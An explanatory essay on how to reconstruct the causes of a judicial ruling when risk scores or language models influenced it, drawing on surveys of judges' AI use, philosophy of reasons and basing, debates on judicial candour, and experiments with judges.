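# Reconstructing what caused a judge's ruling when an AI tool influenced it

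## How judges reach rulings and where AI tools come in

Judges in many countries can now use two kinds of AI tool. Risk scores predict how a defendant will behave, and language models write text in response to instructions. Either can influence a ruling without leaving any sign in the written text. Reconstruction means working out afterwards which factors made a difference to the decision. This was already difficult before AI because nobody could directly observe a judge's thinking, and the tools add another influence that is hard to inspect.

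In an invented case, police arrest a 23-year-old man for breaking into a closed shop at night. He has two earlier convictions for theft, and last year he missed a court date. He lives with his sister and has worked in a warehouse for four months. The prosecutor wants him detained until trial, while his lawyer proposes release with weekly visits to the police station. The first page of his file shows a risk score of "high risk". The judge listens to both lawyers for 15 minutes and decides on detention. The judge then gives a language model the file and a prompt telling it to write reasons for detaining the defendant. The model writes a page and a half of reasons, based mainly on the missed court date. The judge changes two sentences and signs the ruling, which mentions neither the score nor the model.

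The causes of a decision can differ from the reasons a judge gives for it, so the same written ruling could have come about in several ways. The judge might have ordered detention because of the convictions, even without the "high risk" label. Or the judge might have been leaning towards release until seeing that label. The missed court date may have played no part at the hearing, and may fill the written reasons only because detention rulings so often mention such things.

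### What a ruling contains

A ruling on a disputed matter usually has four parts. The findings of fact set out what the court accepts as true, here that the man missed a court date and has two convictions. The law is the rule the court applies, for instance one that allows detention only if no condition of release would reasonably ensure that the defendant returns to court and endangers nobody. The outcome is the order. The reasons explain why these facts, under this rule, lead to detention, and why a weekly visit to the police station would not be enough.

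Many legal systems require judges to give reasons for their rulings. Italy's constitution requires them for all judicial decisions, and the European Court of Human Rights treats them as part of a fair trial. In the United States, federal law requires a judge who orders detention before trial to include written findings of fact and a written statement of reasons. However, juries commonly give no reasons for their verdicts, and judges decide many routine requests in a single line. When a judge does give reasons, the losing side can see why it lost and whether an appeal is worthwhile. Writing them down also helps judges check their own reasoning, since an argument that seemed sound at the hearing sometimes proves weak when written out.

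An appeal court works from the ruling and the record, which consists of the parties' filings, the exhibits and a transcript of the hearing. The record in the detention case would include the risk score if someone had filed it. It would not normally include the judge's notes, earlier drafts or the prompt, because courts treat their internal deliberations as confidential. The appeal judges ask whether the evidence supports the findings, whether the judge applied the right law and whether the outcome was within the judge's discretion. They can answer these questions without learning how the judge reached the decision.

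Judges do not always write their own rulings. In the United States, most federal judges employ law clerks, often recent law graduates who stay for a year or two. Clerks research the law and write memoranda on pending cases. They also frequently prepare the first draft of an opinion, so judges were signing text written by others before AI tools existed.

### Risk scores and language models

To build a risk score, developers search the records of past defendants for facts that correlated with later missing court or being arrested again. They give each fact a weight. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the weights and converts the total into a number or a category. The Public Safety Assessment, used in many US courts, relies on nine facts about age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. Suppose the tool in the detention case gives two points for being under 25, one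 for each earlier conviction and two for a missed court date. The man has six points, and five or more counts as "high risk". Suppose also that 35 of every 100 past defendants with six points missed court or were arrested again. Then the label "high risk" covers a group in which most people did neither. Somebody chose the cut-off, and the label does not show what it is. The job and the sister do not affect the total because the tool has no field for them.

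A language model, by contrast, is a very large mathematical function that developers adjust until it predicts well, across an enormous body of text, which word or fragment of a word comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next fragment from the prompt and the text so far, selects one, adds it and repeats the step. The selection usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield a different text on a second run. Legal products often add a search step, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds the passages in a set of documents that best fit the question and gives them to the model along with it. *Judging AI* (2025), an article by the US district judge Xavier Rodriguez, likens the result to an open-book answer. None of these steps records why a judge decided anything. If prompted for reasons to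 detain the man, the model produces them, and it could also produce reasons to release him if prompted for those instead.

### The points at which a tool can enter

AI tools can enter earliest at the search stage, where a tool that looks for precedents or evidence determines what the judge gets to consider. The judge may not be able to tell from the results that something was left out. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had the model Claude Fable 5 examine a docket of 88,800 public comments on a repeal of federal environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the model worked through more than 500,000 words and wrote a memorandum with citations. Ho and Martin discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had fetched just the top ten results for each search. A judge who had only the polished memorandum would have had no reason to suspect this. In the detention case, a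 similar limit might bring up five rulings that detained people after one missed court date and none of those that released them.

Judges also ask these systems about language and general knowledge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of AI in contract interpretation, cites *Ross*, a case in which the majority and the dissent disagreed about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge and presented competing ChatGPT queries. The study likens a judge who runs a contract through a model in chambers to one who has "commissioned an expert report that no party retained or can cross-examine". The comparison seems fair. The judges in *Ross* at least published their queries, but the parties can't respond to queries that a judge makes privately.

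A summary of the case file influences which parts of the file a judge focuses on. Rodriguez tested an AI summary in a Texas voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. An intern and a commercial tool each described how voters cast ballots from their cars. The intern's account was more focused and drew on one witness's testimony from one day. The tool answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses, with links to the transcript, and the judge used its answer as a way into the evidence. Such links help only if the reader follows them. Suppose the file on the 23-year-old contains a hospital letter that explains the missed court date, and the summary leaves it out. A judge who relied on the summary would then rule in good faith without knowing about the letter.

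A recommendation bears directly on the outcome. The "high risk" label is effectively a recommendation, and a judge can also ask a language model how it would rule. The main worry is anchoring, in which the first number or answer people see influences their later judgement even when they mean to think independently. A recommendation may also reflect a particular legal style. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its results closely matched those of law students. Advice from such a system might draw a judge towards the letter of the rule, but the experiment did not test this because the model decided the cases alone. A trial with judges in Pakistan comes closer to testing it. Judges seem warier of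 recommendations than of other uses of AI. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites interviews in which German judges welcomed the automation of routine orders but were more critical of risk scores.

Some judges may ask for a draft before they have decided. The draft will already contain an outcome, so a judge who disagrees has to discard finished prose and start again. Rodriguez names anchoring as one reason not to let a model stand in for the judge, and he ran his drafting test only after his court had published its ruling on the claims. The tool, built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, returned twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. Current models do much better, which makes their drafts more useful and probably harder for a judge to reject.

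In that test, the parties disagreed about which legal standard governed the free-speech claim. The tool applied strict scrutiny, as the plaintiffs had urged and as the judge had done, but Rodriguez suspects that it did so merely because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for an appeal hearing, it similarly divided them among the issues in proportion to the space each took up in the briefs. If this pattern is general, a prosecutor who files twenty pages against the defence lawyer's two gains an advantage that no rule of law allows. And if the resulting draft applies a defensible legal standard, readers can't tell from it that the volume of briefing determined the choice.

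When the tool drafts a ruling after the judge has decided, as in the detention case, the outcome is already fixed and the tool supplies the stated reasons. Those reasons matter because the defendant must attack them on appeal and later courts may follow them. Using the tool also removes a check on the judge, since someone who tries to justify a detention and finds nothing convincing to write may think again, whereas a model will nearly always produce a justification. The text can also be wrong. Ho and Martin recount that two US federal judges have acknowledged that staff used AI to draft orders with fabricated content. One of those orders attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions as denied when the court had granted them. Rodriguez suggests that a safer use at this stage is to check human-written drafts for mistakes.

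Polishing finished text changes it the least, usually affecting only grammar and flow. But even a small edit can change the legal meaning. If a model changes "he might not return to court" to "he is unlikely to return to court", it turns a concern into a finding, perhaps the one the law requires for detention.

In practice these points overlap. A judge may lean one way after reading the summary, ask for a draft to see how that view looks in writing, and decide while editing it. Even the judge may be unable to say whether the draft came before or after the decision.

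### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna, Rodriguez and colleagues randomly selected 502 of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, about 29% of each group, and emailed them a questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna said that, as far as the team knew, this was the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample.

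Just over 60% of the 112 judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They preferred products built for lawyers, such as Westlaw's research assistant, to general ones such as ChatGPT. A question about tasks drew answers from 110 of the judges, and these fit the points of entry fairly well.

| Point of entry | Task in the questionnaire | Share of 110 judges |
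|---|---|---|
| Search | Conduct legal research | 30.0% |
| Summary of the file | Review documents | 15.5% |
| Recommendation | Inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Recommendation, or more | Make decisions | 1.8% |
| Draft, before or after the decision | Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Polishing | Edit documents filed in cases | 2.7% |

The lower rows represent very few people, with 1.8% being only two judges. The two who use AI to "make decisions" might be describing delegation, which means letting someone or something else make a decision that the law assigns to the judge. They might equally have meant scheduling, since the questionnaire did not ask which decisions.

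The sample was random, but nearly four in five of the judges selected never answered, and they may use AI more or less than those who did. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way for an answer that half the judges gave, which accounts only for chance in selecting the sample. Response rates ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, of whom six replied. Magistrate judges, who conduct many of the federal detention hearings, sent 32 replies, and four of them reported daily use. The answers also varied with the wording of the question, as 38.4% said they had never used any of the listed tools but 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges ticked that box after reporting that they used a tool, including three who used one weekly.

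The data on state courts, which hear most American cases, are weaker. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) covers a survey of 443 state and local judges and court professionals, 17% of whom said their court was using generative AI, which includes language models. *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, from the non-profit National Center for State Courts (NCSC), reports that in the following year's survey judges and staff were using AI mainly for drafting, editing and research. Drafting is much more prominent there than in the federal survey, though the state figures include staff as well as judges, and letters as well as rulings.

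NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on late-2025 interviews with 13 judges, all early adopters. Every one insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". According to Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several compared the tool to a judicial intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. That habit is sensible, but the judges were describing their own behavior, and nobody checked their accounts against their files.

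The most often repeated worldwide figure is that 44% of "judicial operators" use AI tools. UNDP, the United Nations Development Programme, quotes it from a survey by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The survey had just over 500 respondents in 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. But it dates from 2023, and the figure is not for judges alone, because the UNESCO text in *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments* (Tse, 2024) counts prosecutors and lawyers among the operators. All these surveys centre on language models, so they don't show how many judges see a risk score.

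A judge's staff may also use AI. In the federal survey, 39.8% of judges said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, while 30.0% said they did so themselves. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to exaggerate it. One judge wrote that law clerks were the main users, and another was "not certain whether they use any type of AI".

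## The causes of a decision and the reasons given for it

A person who asks why the judge detained the 23-year-old could be asking any of three questions.

Someone who asks why a judge ordered detention may be asking any of three questions. The first is what supports the outcome. A consideration supports detention if it counts in favour of it under the law and the evidence, and detention is justified if the supporting considerations are together strong enough, even if the judge thought of none of them. The second is what the judge took as the reason, meaning the consideration the judge believed settled the matter. The third is what made the difference, which includes every causal factor, even those the judge never noticed. The reasons stated in the ruling are separate, because a consideration the judge cites can answer all three questions, some of them or none.

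*Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to philosophical work on reasons for belief, uses an example to distinguish the causes of a belief from a person's own reasons for it. A brain lesion gives Jessie some groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why Jessie has the beliefs, but Jessie has no reasons for them. Similarly, a judge's tiredness after a long list of hearings, or a label glimpsed on the first page of a file, could cause a ruling without being one of the judge's reasons for it.

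Suppose the judge was leaning towards release, saw the label "high risk" and chose detention, but believed the two convictions were the reason. In that case, the label changed the decision. The ruling cites the missed court date, which legally supports detention. Nobody noticed that the missed date also added two points to the man's risk score, without which he would have been below the cut-off for "high risk".

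### Reasons as causes

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought that people's reasons could not cause their actions. They thought that giving a reason meant redescribing the act so that it fits a familiar pattern. For example, when we see a driver's arm go up and learn that a turn is coming, we understand the movement as a signal. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening paper of Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), did more than any other work to change their minds.

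According to Davidson, a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to acts of a certain kind and believes that this act is of that kind. A judge might want defendants to turn up for trial, for instance, and believe that detention will ensure that this one does. But a person can have such a reason and perform the act without acting for that reason. A driver who knows he ought to signal might raise his arm to wave to a friend instead. Davidson distinguishes the reason a person acted on from a reason he merely had by whether it caused the act.

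One objection to treating reasons as causes is that causes involve general laws and reasons do not. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that when we say someone acted because of a threat, we don't imply that the same thing would happen in the same circumstances. Davidson replied that many ordinary causal claims are like this. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. On his view, some law must cover the event, but it may be a law about nerve cells rather than reasons. If Davidson is right, a claim about what caused one ruling can be true even if nobody can predict the judge's rulings in general.

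Another objection is that people know their own reasons directly but need evidence to discover causes. Davidson agreed that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but thought they could be wrong, particularly when they have two reasons and like one of them better. His example is someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. A judge could be mistaken in the same way about whether the convictions or the label settled a case, and would probably prefer to think it was the convictions. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

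According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, the view that reasons are causes is now dominant and often treated as obviously true. Not everyone accepts Davidson's version of it. *Reasons for Action* (2011), for example, argues that his version has caused confusion and offers a more minimal account. Davidson calls any explanation of an act by the agent's reason a "rationalization", without implying any pretence. Here, a rationalisation means a justification composed after the decision and presented as what led to it.

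### The basing relation

Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief make a similar distinction for beliefs. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, imagines two students who have done exceptionally well in a course and expect an A. Anna expects it because of her results, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Barry has the same evidence but doesn't base his belief on it. The link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it is called the basing relation. A judge is in Barry's position if the file contains good grounds for detention but only the label causes the judge to believe that the man should be detained.

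Philosophers disagree about what it means to base a belief on a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* distinguishes causal theories, which require the reason to produce or sustain the belief, from doxastic theories, which require only that the person believes the reason is a good one. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes a dispositional account, on which basing depends on whether the person would be inclined to revise or drop the belief if they lost the reason.

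Causal theories have trouble with causes that work by the wrong route. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea, scalds his leg and believes that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause that belief but is no evidence for it. In the detention case, the missed court date took a comparable route, reaching the judge only as two points inside a total. To solve this problem, Ye adds the condition that the reason must have its effect because the person believes that it supports the conclusion. The missed date fails this condition, since it would have added two points whatever the judge thought about missed court dates. So even if the ruling states the missed date as a reason, proof that the date made a difference would not show that the judge based the ruling on it.

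### The hunch and the written opinion

American lawyers argued about the gap between decisions and written reasons long before this philosophical work. The legal realists, a loose group of judges and scholars active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, doubted that judges reach results by deducing them from rules. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described how he decided cases as a federal trial judge in Texas. He decided plain cases more or less offhand. In difficult ones, he reviewed all the material, thought it over and waited for a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connected the question to a decision. He looked for legal categories to support the result only after the hunch came, and he called the written opinion an "apologia" for the decision. In one patent case, he told the lawyers he would wait to see whether the device struck him as a real invention. It did,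 and he wrote an opinion with so much legal argument that even the lawyer who had been impatient with talk of hunches accepted the result.

Hutcheson thought good judges should work like this. Jerome Frank, in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), agreed that judges commonly start from a conclusion and work back to premises, but was more troubled by it. Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, recalls that the realists accused judges of not understanding their own decisions and demanded that judges recognise and disclose what influenced them.

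Hutcheson's article is one judge's account of himself, supported by anecdotes and quotations. Even if it is accurate, it proves less about causes than it might seem to, because a hunch that comes after days with the file may well be a response to the evidence. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats good legal intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads people to the right path. If the missed court date gave the judge a strong feeling that the man would not come back, an opinion citing the missed date would name the true cause, even though the judge wrote it after deciding.

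Richard Wasserstrom's *The Judicial Decision* (1961) accepted what the realists had observed without giving up on legal reasoning. Wasserstrom distinguished discovery, the process by which a judge arrives at a result, from justification, the process of showing that the result is right. Scientists make a similar distinction, since a chemist may get an idea from a dream but still has to test it in the laboratory. Wasserstrom proposed a two-level procedure for justification. The decision must fall under a rule of law, as in a system of precedent, but considerations of justice also bear directly on whether it is justified. He admitted that this left the procedure imprecise at some crucial points.

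### The argument that only justification matters

From Wasserstrom's separation it is tempting to conclude that the law has no interest in discovery at all. The argument would go like this:

1. What matters legally about a ruling is whether the law and the evidence justify the outcome.
2. Whether they do depends on the quality of the reasons, and the way the judge arrived at the outcome has no bearing on it.
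3. A party who receives a sufficient justification has received everything the court owes.
4. It therefore makes no legal difference what caused the decision, or whether the judge believed the reasons.

According to *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008), the legal philosopher Martin Golding thought it unfortunate if a judge does not sincerely hold the reasons stated for a decision, but irrelevant to whether the decision is justifiable.

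The argument rests on too narrow an idea of what matters legally. If the judge took a bribe to detain the man, the ruling would not stand, even if its written reasons were flawless. It also matters legally who decides and whether that person is impartial, and these are facts about how the ruling came about. Schwartzman adds that people argue their case in court expecting the judge to respond to the strength of their arguments. A judge who ignores the arguments lets them down even if the outcome is correct. Separate rules could deal with bribery and leave everything else to justification, but that would not settle what to do about influences that no separate rule covers, and a risk score may be one.

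Golding's claim about quality is much stronger, at least where the law dictates one answer. If a statute required detention for everyone who had ever missed a court date, the judge's thoughts would hardly matter. But in many detention hearings, the law allows the judge to either detain or release the defendant. If either ruling would be justified, the justification cannot explain why the defendant is in jail, so the explanation has to come from what caused the ruling.

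The court probably also owes more than a sufficient justification. The man's lawyer will attack the missed court date on appeal because the ruling relies on it. If the label actually led to the ruling, the lawyer never gets to argue that the label proves little. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that the ruling will be overturned anyway if its stated reasons fail. But the case may go back to the same judge, who remembers the label and can have a model write different reasons within a minute.

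### The argument for sincerity and causation

The opposing case comes mainly from writers on judicial candour, roughly judges' openness about their reasons. Schwartzman defends the first three steps below. The argument that rulings should reveal their causes also requires the last step.

1. A ruling is backed by the force of the state, often against someone who never chose to be in court, so the judge must have sufficient reasons for it.
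2. The judge must publish these reasons so that the people bound by the ruling can understand and challenge them.
3. The judge must believe the published reasons.
4. The published reasons must be what moved the judge.

Almost everyone agrees that judges need reasons for their rulings, but the duty to publish those reasons has more exceptions. A trial judge may sustain an objection without explanation, and the US Supreme Court almost never explains why it agrees or refuses to hear a case (Fallon, 2017, *A Theory of Judicial Candor*). The argument therefore works best for rulings that must come with reasons, such as federal detention orders.

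Schwartzman concedes that a judge can publish a sufficient reason without believing it, or sincerely publish one that is too weak to justify the ruling. But he argues that judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons when they believe them. This may be less true when a capable model does the drafting, because a judge can then sign good arguments without holding any view on them. His other point, that nobody else can examine or improve on grounds that judges conceal, still applies.

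Critics of the sincerity requirement say that judges sometimes need to compromise or dissemble, for instance to present a united court or keep the public's support. Posner, in *One Judge's Views*, thinks judges tend to be less than candid. He writes that they like to say they merely apply the law, partly to deflect hostility from the losing side. Schwartzman finds little evidence that more sincerity would damage relations between judges or the standing of courts, and he thinks the duty to give honest reasons would not depend on these effects anyway.

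The hardest step to defend is the inference from a judge's belief in a reason to that reason having caused the ruling. Metzger, in *Remarks of Gillian E. Metzger*, calls for candour about "what's really driving a judicial decision", but the usual definitions of candour demand less. For Schwartzman, speakers are sincere if they believe what they intend to say. He imagines an appeals judge who thinks either of two grounds would justify the outcome. The judge prefers the ground that would extend the law, but two colleagues reject it, so the judge bases the opinion on the other. The opinion is sincere even though it omits the ground the judge found more compelling.

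David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) also ties the duty of candor to what the judge believes. Shapiro is mainly concerned with judges who write or support statements they don't believe, though he also objects to omissions that a judge knows will mislead. Fallon distinguishes a minimal obligation from an ideal. Under the minimal obligation, judges must use only arguments they believe to be valid, must not deliberately mislead, and must try to make their reasoning intelligible. Judges who leave out another factor that decided the outcome don't normally breach this obligation, but they fall short of the ideal, which includes disclosing the moral and policy judgements that moved them.

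On Shapiro's and Fallon's accounts, a judge who knows that the label made the difference and writes as if there had been no label may well be misleading the reader. But a judge who honestly believes that the convictions settled the case can leave out the label without breaching a duty of honesty, because that duty does not cover causes the judge is unaware of.

One response is to ask judges to examine themselves. Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, describes the orthodox view that judges should be honest with the public and with themselves about how they decide. Altman disagrees. As Schwartzman summarises the argument, judges who overestimate how far legal rules determine outcomes may show more restraint because of that false belief, which introspection could destroy. Even if this is true, such restraint offers little protection against an influence the judge has not noticed.

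The reason to care about what caused a ruling must therefore be something other than honesty. The bribery example and the misdirected appeal suggest that defendants' interests provide such a reason. Defendants have an interest in an impartial decision and in a chance to contest what actually counted against them, and a judge can deny them both without lying.

### Four hard cases

In each of these four versions of the detention case, the signed ruling could be the same page and a half, word for word.

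In one version, the judge decides at the hearing and then finds reasons in a model's draft. The draft cannot have caused a decision already made, so a ruling that presents the draft's reasons as what led to detention contains a rationalisation. But the judge still has to sign, and may come to believe those reasons while reading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can acquire a belief in one way and later base it on something else. Suppose the hospital letter explaining the missed court date turns up before the judge signs. The missed date had become part of the judge's basis for detention if the judge would now reconsider, but not if the judge would just prompt the model for another reason.

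Theories of what it takes to base a belief on a reason differ over a judge who sincerely accepts the draft's reasons but would never have reconsidered. The standard test case is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, who trusts the cards when they indicate that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent, and recognises that it is correct. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to see one culprit for all of them, and only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, and on doxastic theories his belief can be based on it. Alvin Goldman replied that someone who believes solely because of the cards has no justified belief. On either view, the cards explain the lawyer's conviction, and a reconstruction of the judge's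 ruling has to find whatever played the same role.

In another version, an undecided judge asks for a draft in favour of detention and finds its passage on the missed court date persuasive. The stated reason is now also the judge's own reason and a cause of the ruling. The ruling is therefore sincere and accurate, but incomplete, because the draft also made a difference and the ruling doesn't mention it. Lawyers also persuade judges, and Hutcheson thought that the pressure of their advocacy improved decisions. Unlike a lawyer's brief, however, the draft gets no answer from the other side. The judge did assess the argument, so this is not obviously delegation, but the judge had asked only for reasons to detain, and that request determined which argument there was to assess. The draft's fluent style may have been what persuaded the judge. One test is whether the same argument would have convinced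 the judge if it had been clumsily written.

Asking whether a factor made a difference to a ruling can mislead when the judge would have ruled the same way for another reason. Suppose the judge weighed the convictions and the label, and either was enough for detention. The judge would then have ordered detention even without the label, or after giving the convictions no weight. By a simple test neither made a difference, which can't be right, since something produced the detention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre, where the centre leg or the other four could hold the table up. A common remedy is to set aside the other sufficient causes and ask whether the remaining one then makes a difference. Formal tests for single cases face the same difficulty.

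It would be different if the judge had seen the label, decided at once and never thought about the convictions. The convictions would then have been only a backup reason, which could have led to the ruling but didn't. Marshall Swain's theory of basing counts some backup reasons as reasons on which a belief is based. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. Without the measurement, her belief about the period could have supported her belief about the length, but she plainly did not learn the length that way. Tolliver's objection seems right for rulings too. "I would have detained him anyway" may be a good answer to the complaint that the label changed the outcome, but it doesn't show that the convictions caused the ruling, and a judge can easily come to believe it afterwards.

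Finally, the judge may sign the draft unread. The reasons in it are not the judge's, even if they are excellent. Schwartzman observes that someone who says a thing without intending to say it is neither sincere nor insincere, which roughly fits a judge who does not know what the draft contains. The signature still presents the draft's reasons as the judge's own. In Davidson's example, a man who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a prowler, but his reason for flipping the switch is not a reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, the judge's reason for signing, perhaps trust in the model or a wish to clear a backlog, is not a reason for detaining anyone.

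The ruling could still pass Golding's test, which concerns only the quality of the reasoning, but it could not satisfy Schwartzman's basic principle, which requires judges to have a considered view of how to resolve the parties' claims even when they publish no reasons. Much therefore depends on what the judge did before signing. If the judge weighed the case at the hearing and chose detention, the judge made the decision, and only the written reasons are not the judge's own. If the model also chose the outcome, the judge delegated the decision, and an explanation of why the man is in jail has to begin with the prompt, the file and the model.

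## How well judges' stated reasons match what moved them

Judges' written reasons were an imperfect guide to what caused their rulings long before language models existed. The size of that gap between reasons and causes is the baseline for assessing whether an AI tool makes reconstruction harder or easier. Researchers have to look for the gap indirectly, by changing one detail of a case to see whether rulings change, searching many past rulings for patterns, or testing how well people know what influenced them.

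### An experiment with federal judges

The most direct evidence comes from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). At a training seminar, 32 US federal judges (later analyses exclude one) each decided the same appeal on a tablet and wrote a short explanation. The researchers adapted the appeal from a real case at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and salaried officers to an allied armed group that shelled and massacred civilians in Bosnia. Both sides agreed that he knew about these crimes but had not aimed his help at them. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting. The appeal turned on whether that offence requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the prosecution accepted that he must go free if it does.

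The judges had up to 55 minutes. They received two short briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision by the same appeals court. The last three came to more than 50,000 words, so the judges had to choose what to read, as they do at work.

The earlier decision that judges received and the description of the general both varied at random. Some judges received *Šainović*, which rejects the "specific direction" requirement after a long discussion, and others received *Vasiljević*, which includes the requirement in a brief definition. Neither decision was binding, but lawyers would normally expect either to carry some weight. In one version, the general was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the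 tribunal and said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Both men had given the same help with the same knowledge. Their later attitudes could affect the sentence, but on the usual view they have no bearing on guilt.

Law professors who answered a survey predicted that the earlier decision would matter more than the general's character. The votes went the other way. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists each judge's vote and reasons, which give these totals:

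| Convictions upheld | *Šainović* (favours conviction) | *Vasiljević* (favours acquittal) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 |
| Both | 11 of 18 | 9 of 14 | 20 of 32 |

Of the judges who heard Vuković's case, 87% upheld the conviction, compared with 41% of those who heard Horvat's. According to the working-paper version by Spamann and Klöhn, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred such experiments. The earlier decision made no detectable difference. Three judges voted to reverse but then argued for upholding the conviction, so they seem to have pressed the wrong button. Counting them by their arguments changes the totals to 14 of 15 for Vuković and 9 of 17 for Horvat, a gap of 40 percentage points.

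None of this shows in the written reasons. Twenty judges discussed the earlier decision, but only ten of them followed it. *Judge AI* reports that about a third cited the statute and 16% discussed policy. No judge gave the general's character as a reason. One mentioned Horvat's remorse, but dismissed it and voted to uphold the conviction.

The reasons are also hard to fault as law. A judge who freed Horvat despite *Šainović* wrote that the offence "should not be read so broadly as to criminalize general logistical support". A judge who upheld Vuković's conviction conceded that the key passage of *Šainović* had not been necessary to its outcome, but still wanted the passage "transformed into decisional law". Both judges may well have believed the reasons they gave.

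Taken at face value, the corrected figures suggest that at least 40 of every 100 judges would have ruled differently if they had been given the other general. The experiment cannot show which judges these were, because each was given only one general's case. More than half of the judges who had Horvat upheld his conviction, so many of those who had Vuković would presumably have upheld Horvat's conviction too. Vuković's character made no difference to how these judges ruled, but their reasons look much the same as those of the judges it did sway.

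### How far the result holds

With so few judges, a handful of votes can change the result a lot, and striking effects in small studies often shrink when researchers repeat them. This effect shrank in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), in which 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the original Americans, decided the same appeal. They upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction only nine percentage points more often, a gap that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.06). In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

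Other experiments do find an effect. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie gave many more judges short written scenarios, and the judges tended to rule for the more sympathetic party on legal questions. Feelings about a party probably sway some rulings, but the 45-point figure is an unreliable estimate of how many.

Another complaint is that the case was artificial. These judges applied unfamiliar law, had no colleagues to argue with and sent nobody to prison. A judge who spends weeks on an opinion might discover that a first impression won't hold up. But the judge in the invented detention case heard the lawyers for 15 minutes, much less time than the experiment allowed. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to reveal much about real courts.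 The choice of participants mattered here. Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same appeal to 91 law students. Like most language models given the case, the students followed the precedent and showed no clear effect of sympathy.

The two generals differed in nationality as well as likeability. Horvat had also worked with NATO, and only the brief against Vuković urged the court to make a strong statement about generals at headquarters. Any of these differences might have moved the judges, so "sympathy" here refers to all of them together.

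*Judge AI* raises the possibility that remorse was legally relevant after all, since a judge might take it as a sign that the general had lacked a guilty mind. This is hard to reconcile with the agreed facts, which state that he knew about the crimes. *Judge AI* also notes that none of the judges made the argument in their reasons, but this is weak evidence against it because the point of the experiment is that judges may leave out what moved them.

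A judge can properly rely on a factor that the stated reasons omit. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the appeal to 48 judges in China, where the Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small official selection. Some of the judges received a third precedent, the real tribunal's acquittal on the same facts with the names changed, and 60% of them reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the weaker precedents. According to the tablets' logs, the judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, but only 29% of all the judges mentioned a precedent in their reasons. They had apparently used a sensible legal source and followed the local convention of not mentioning it.

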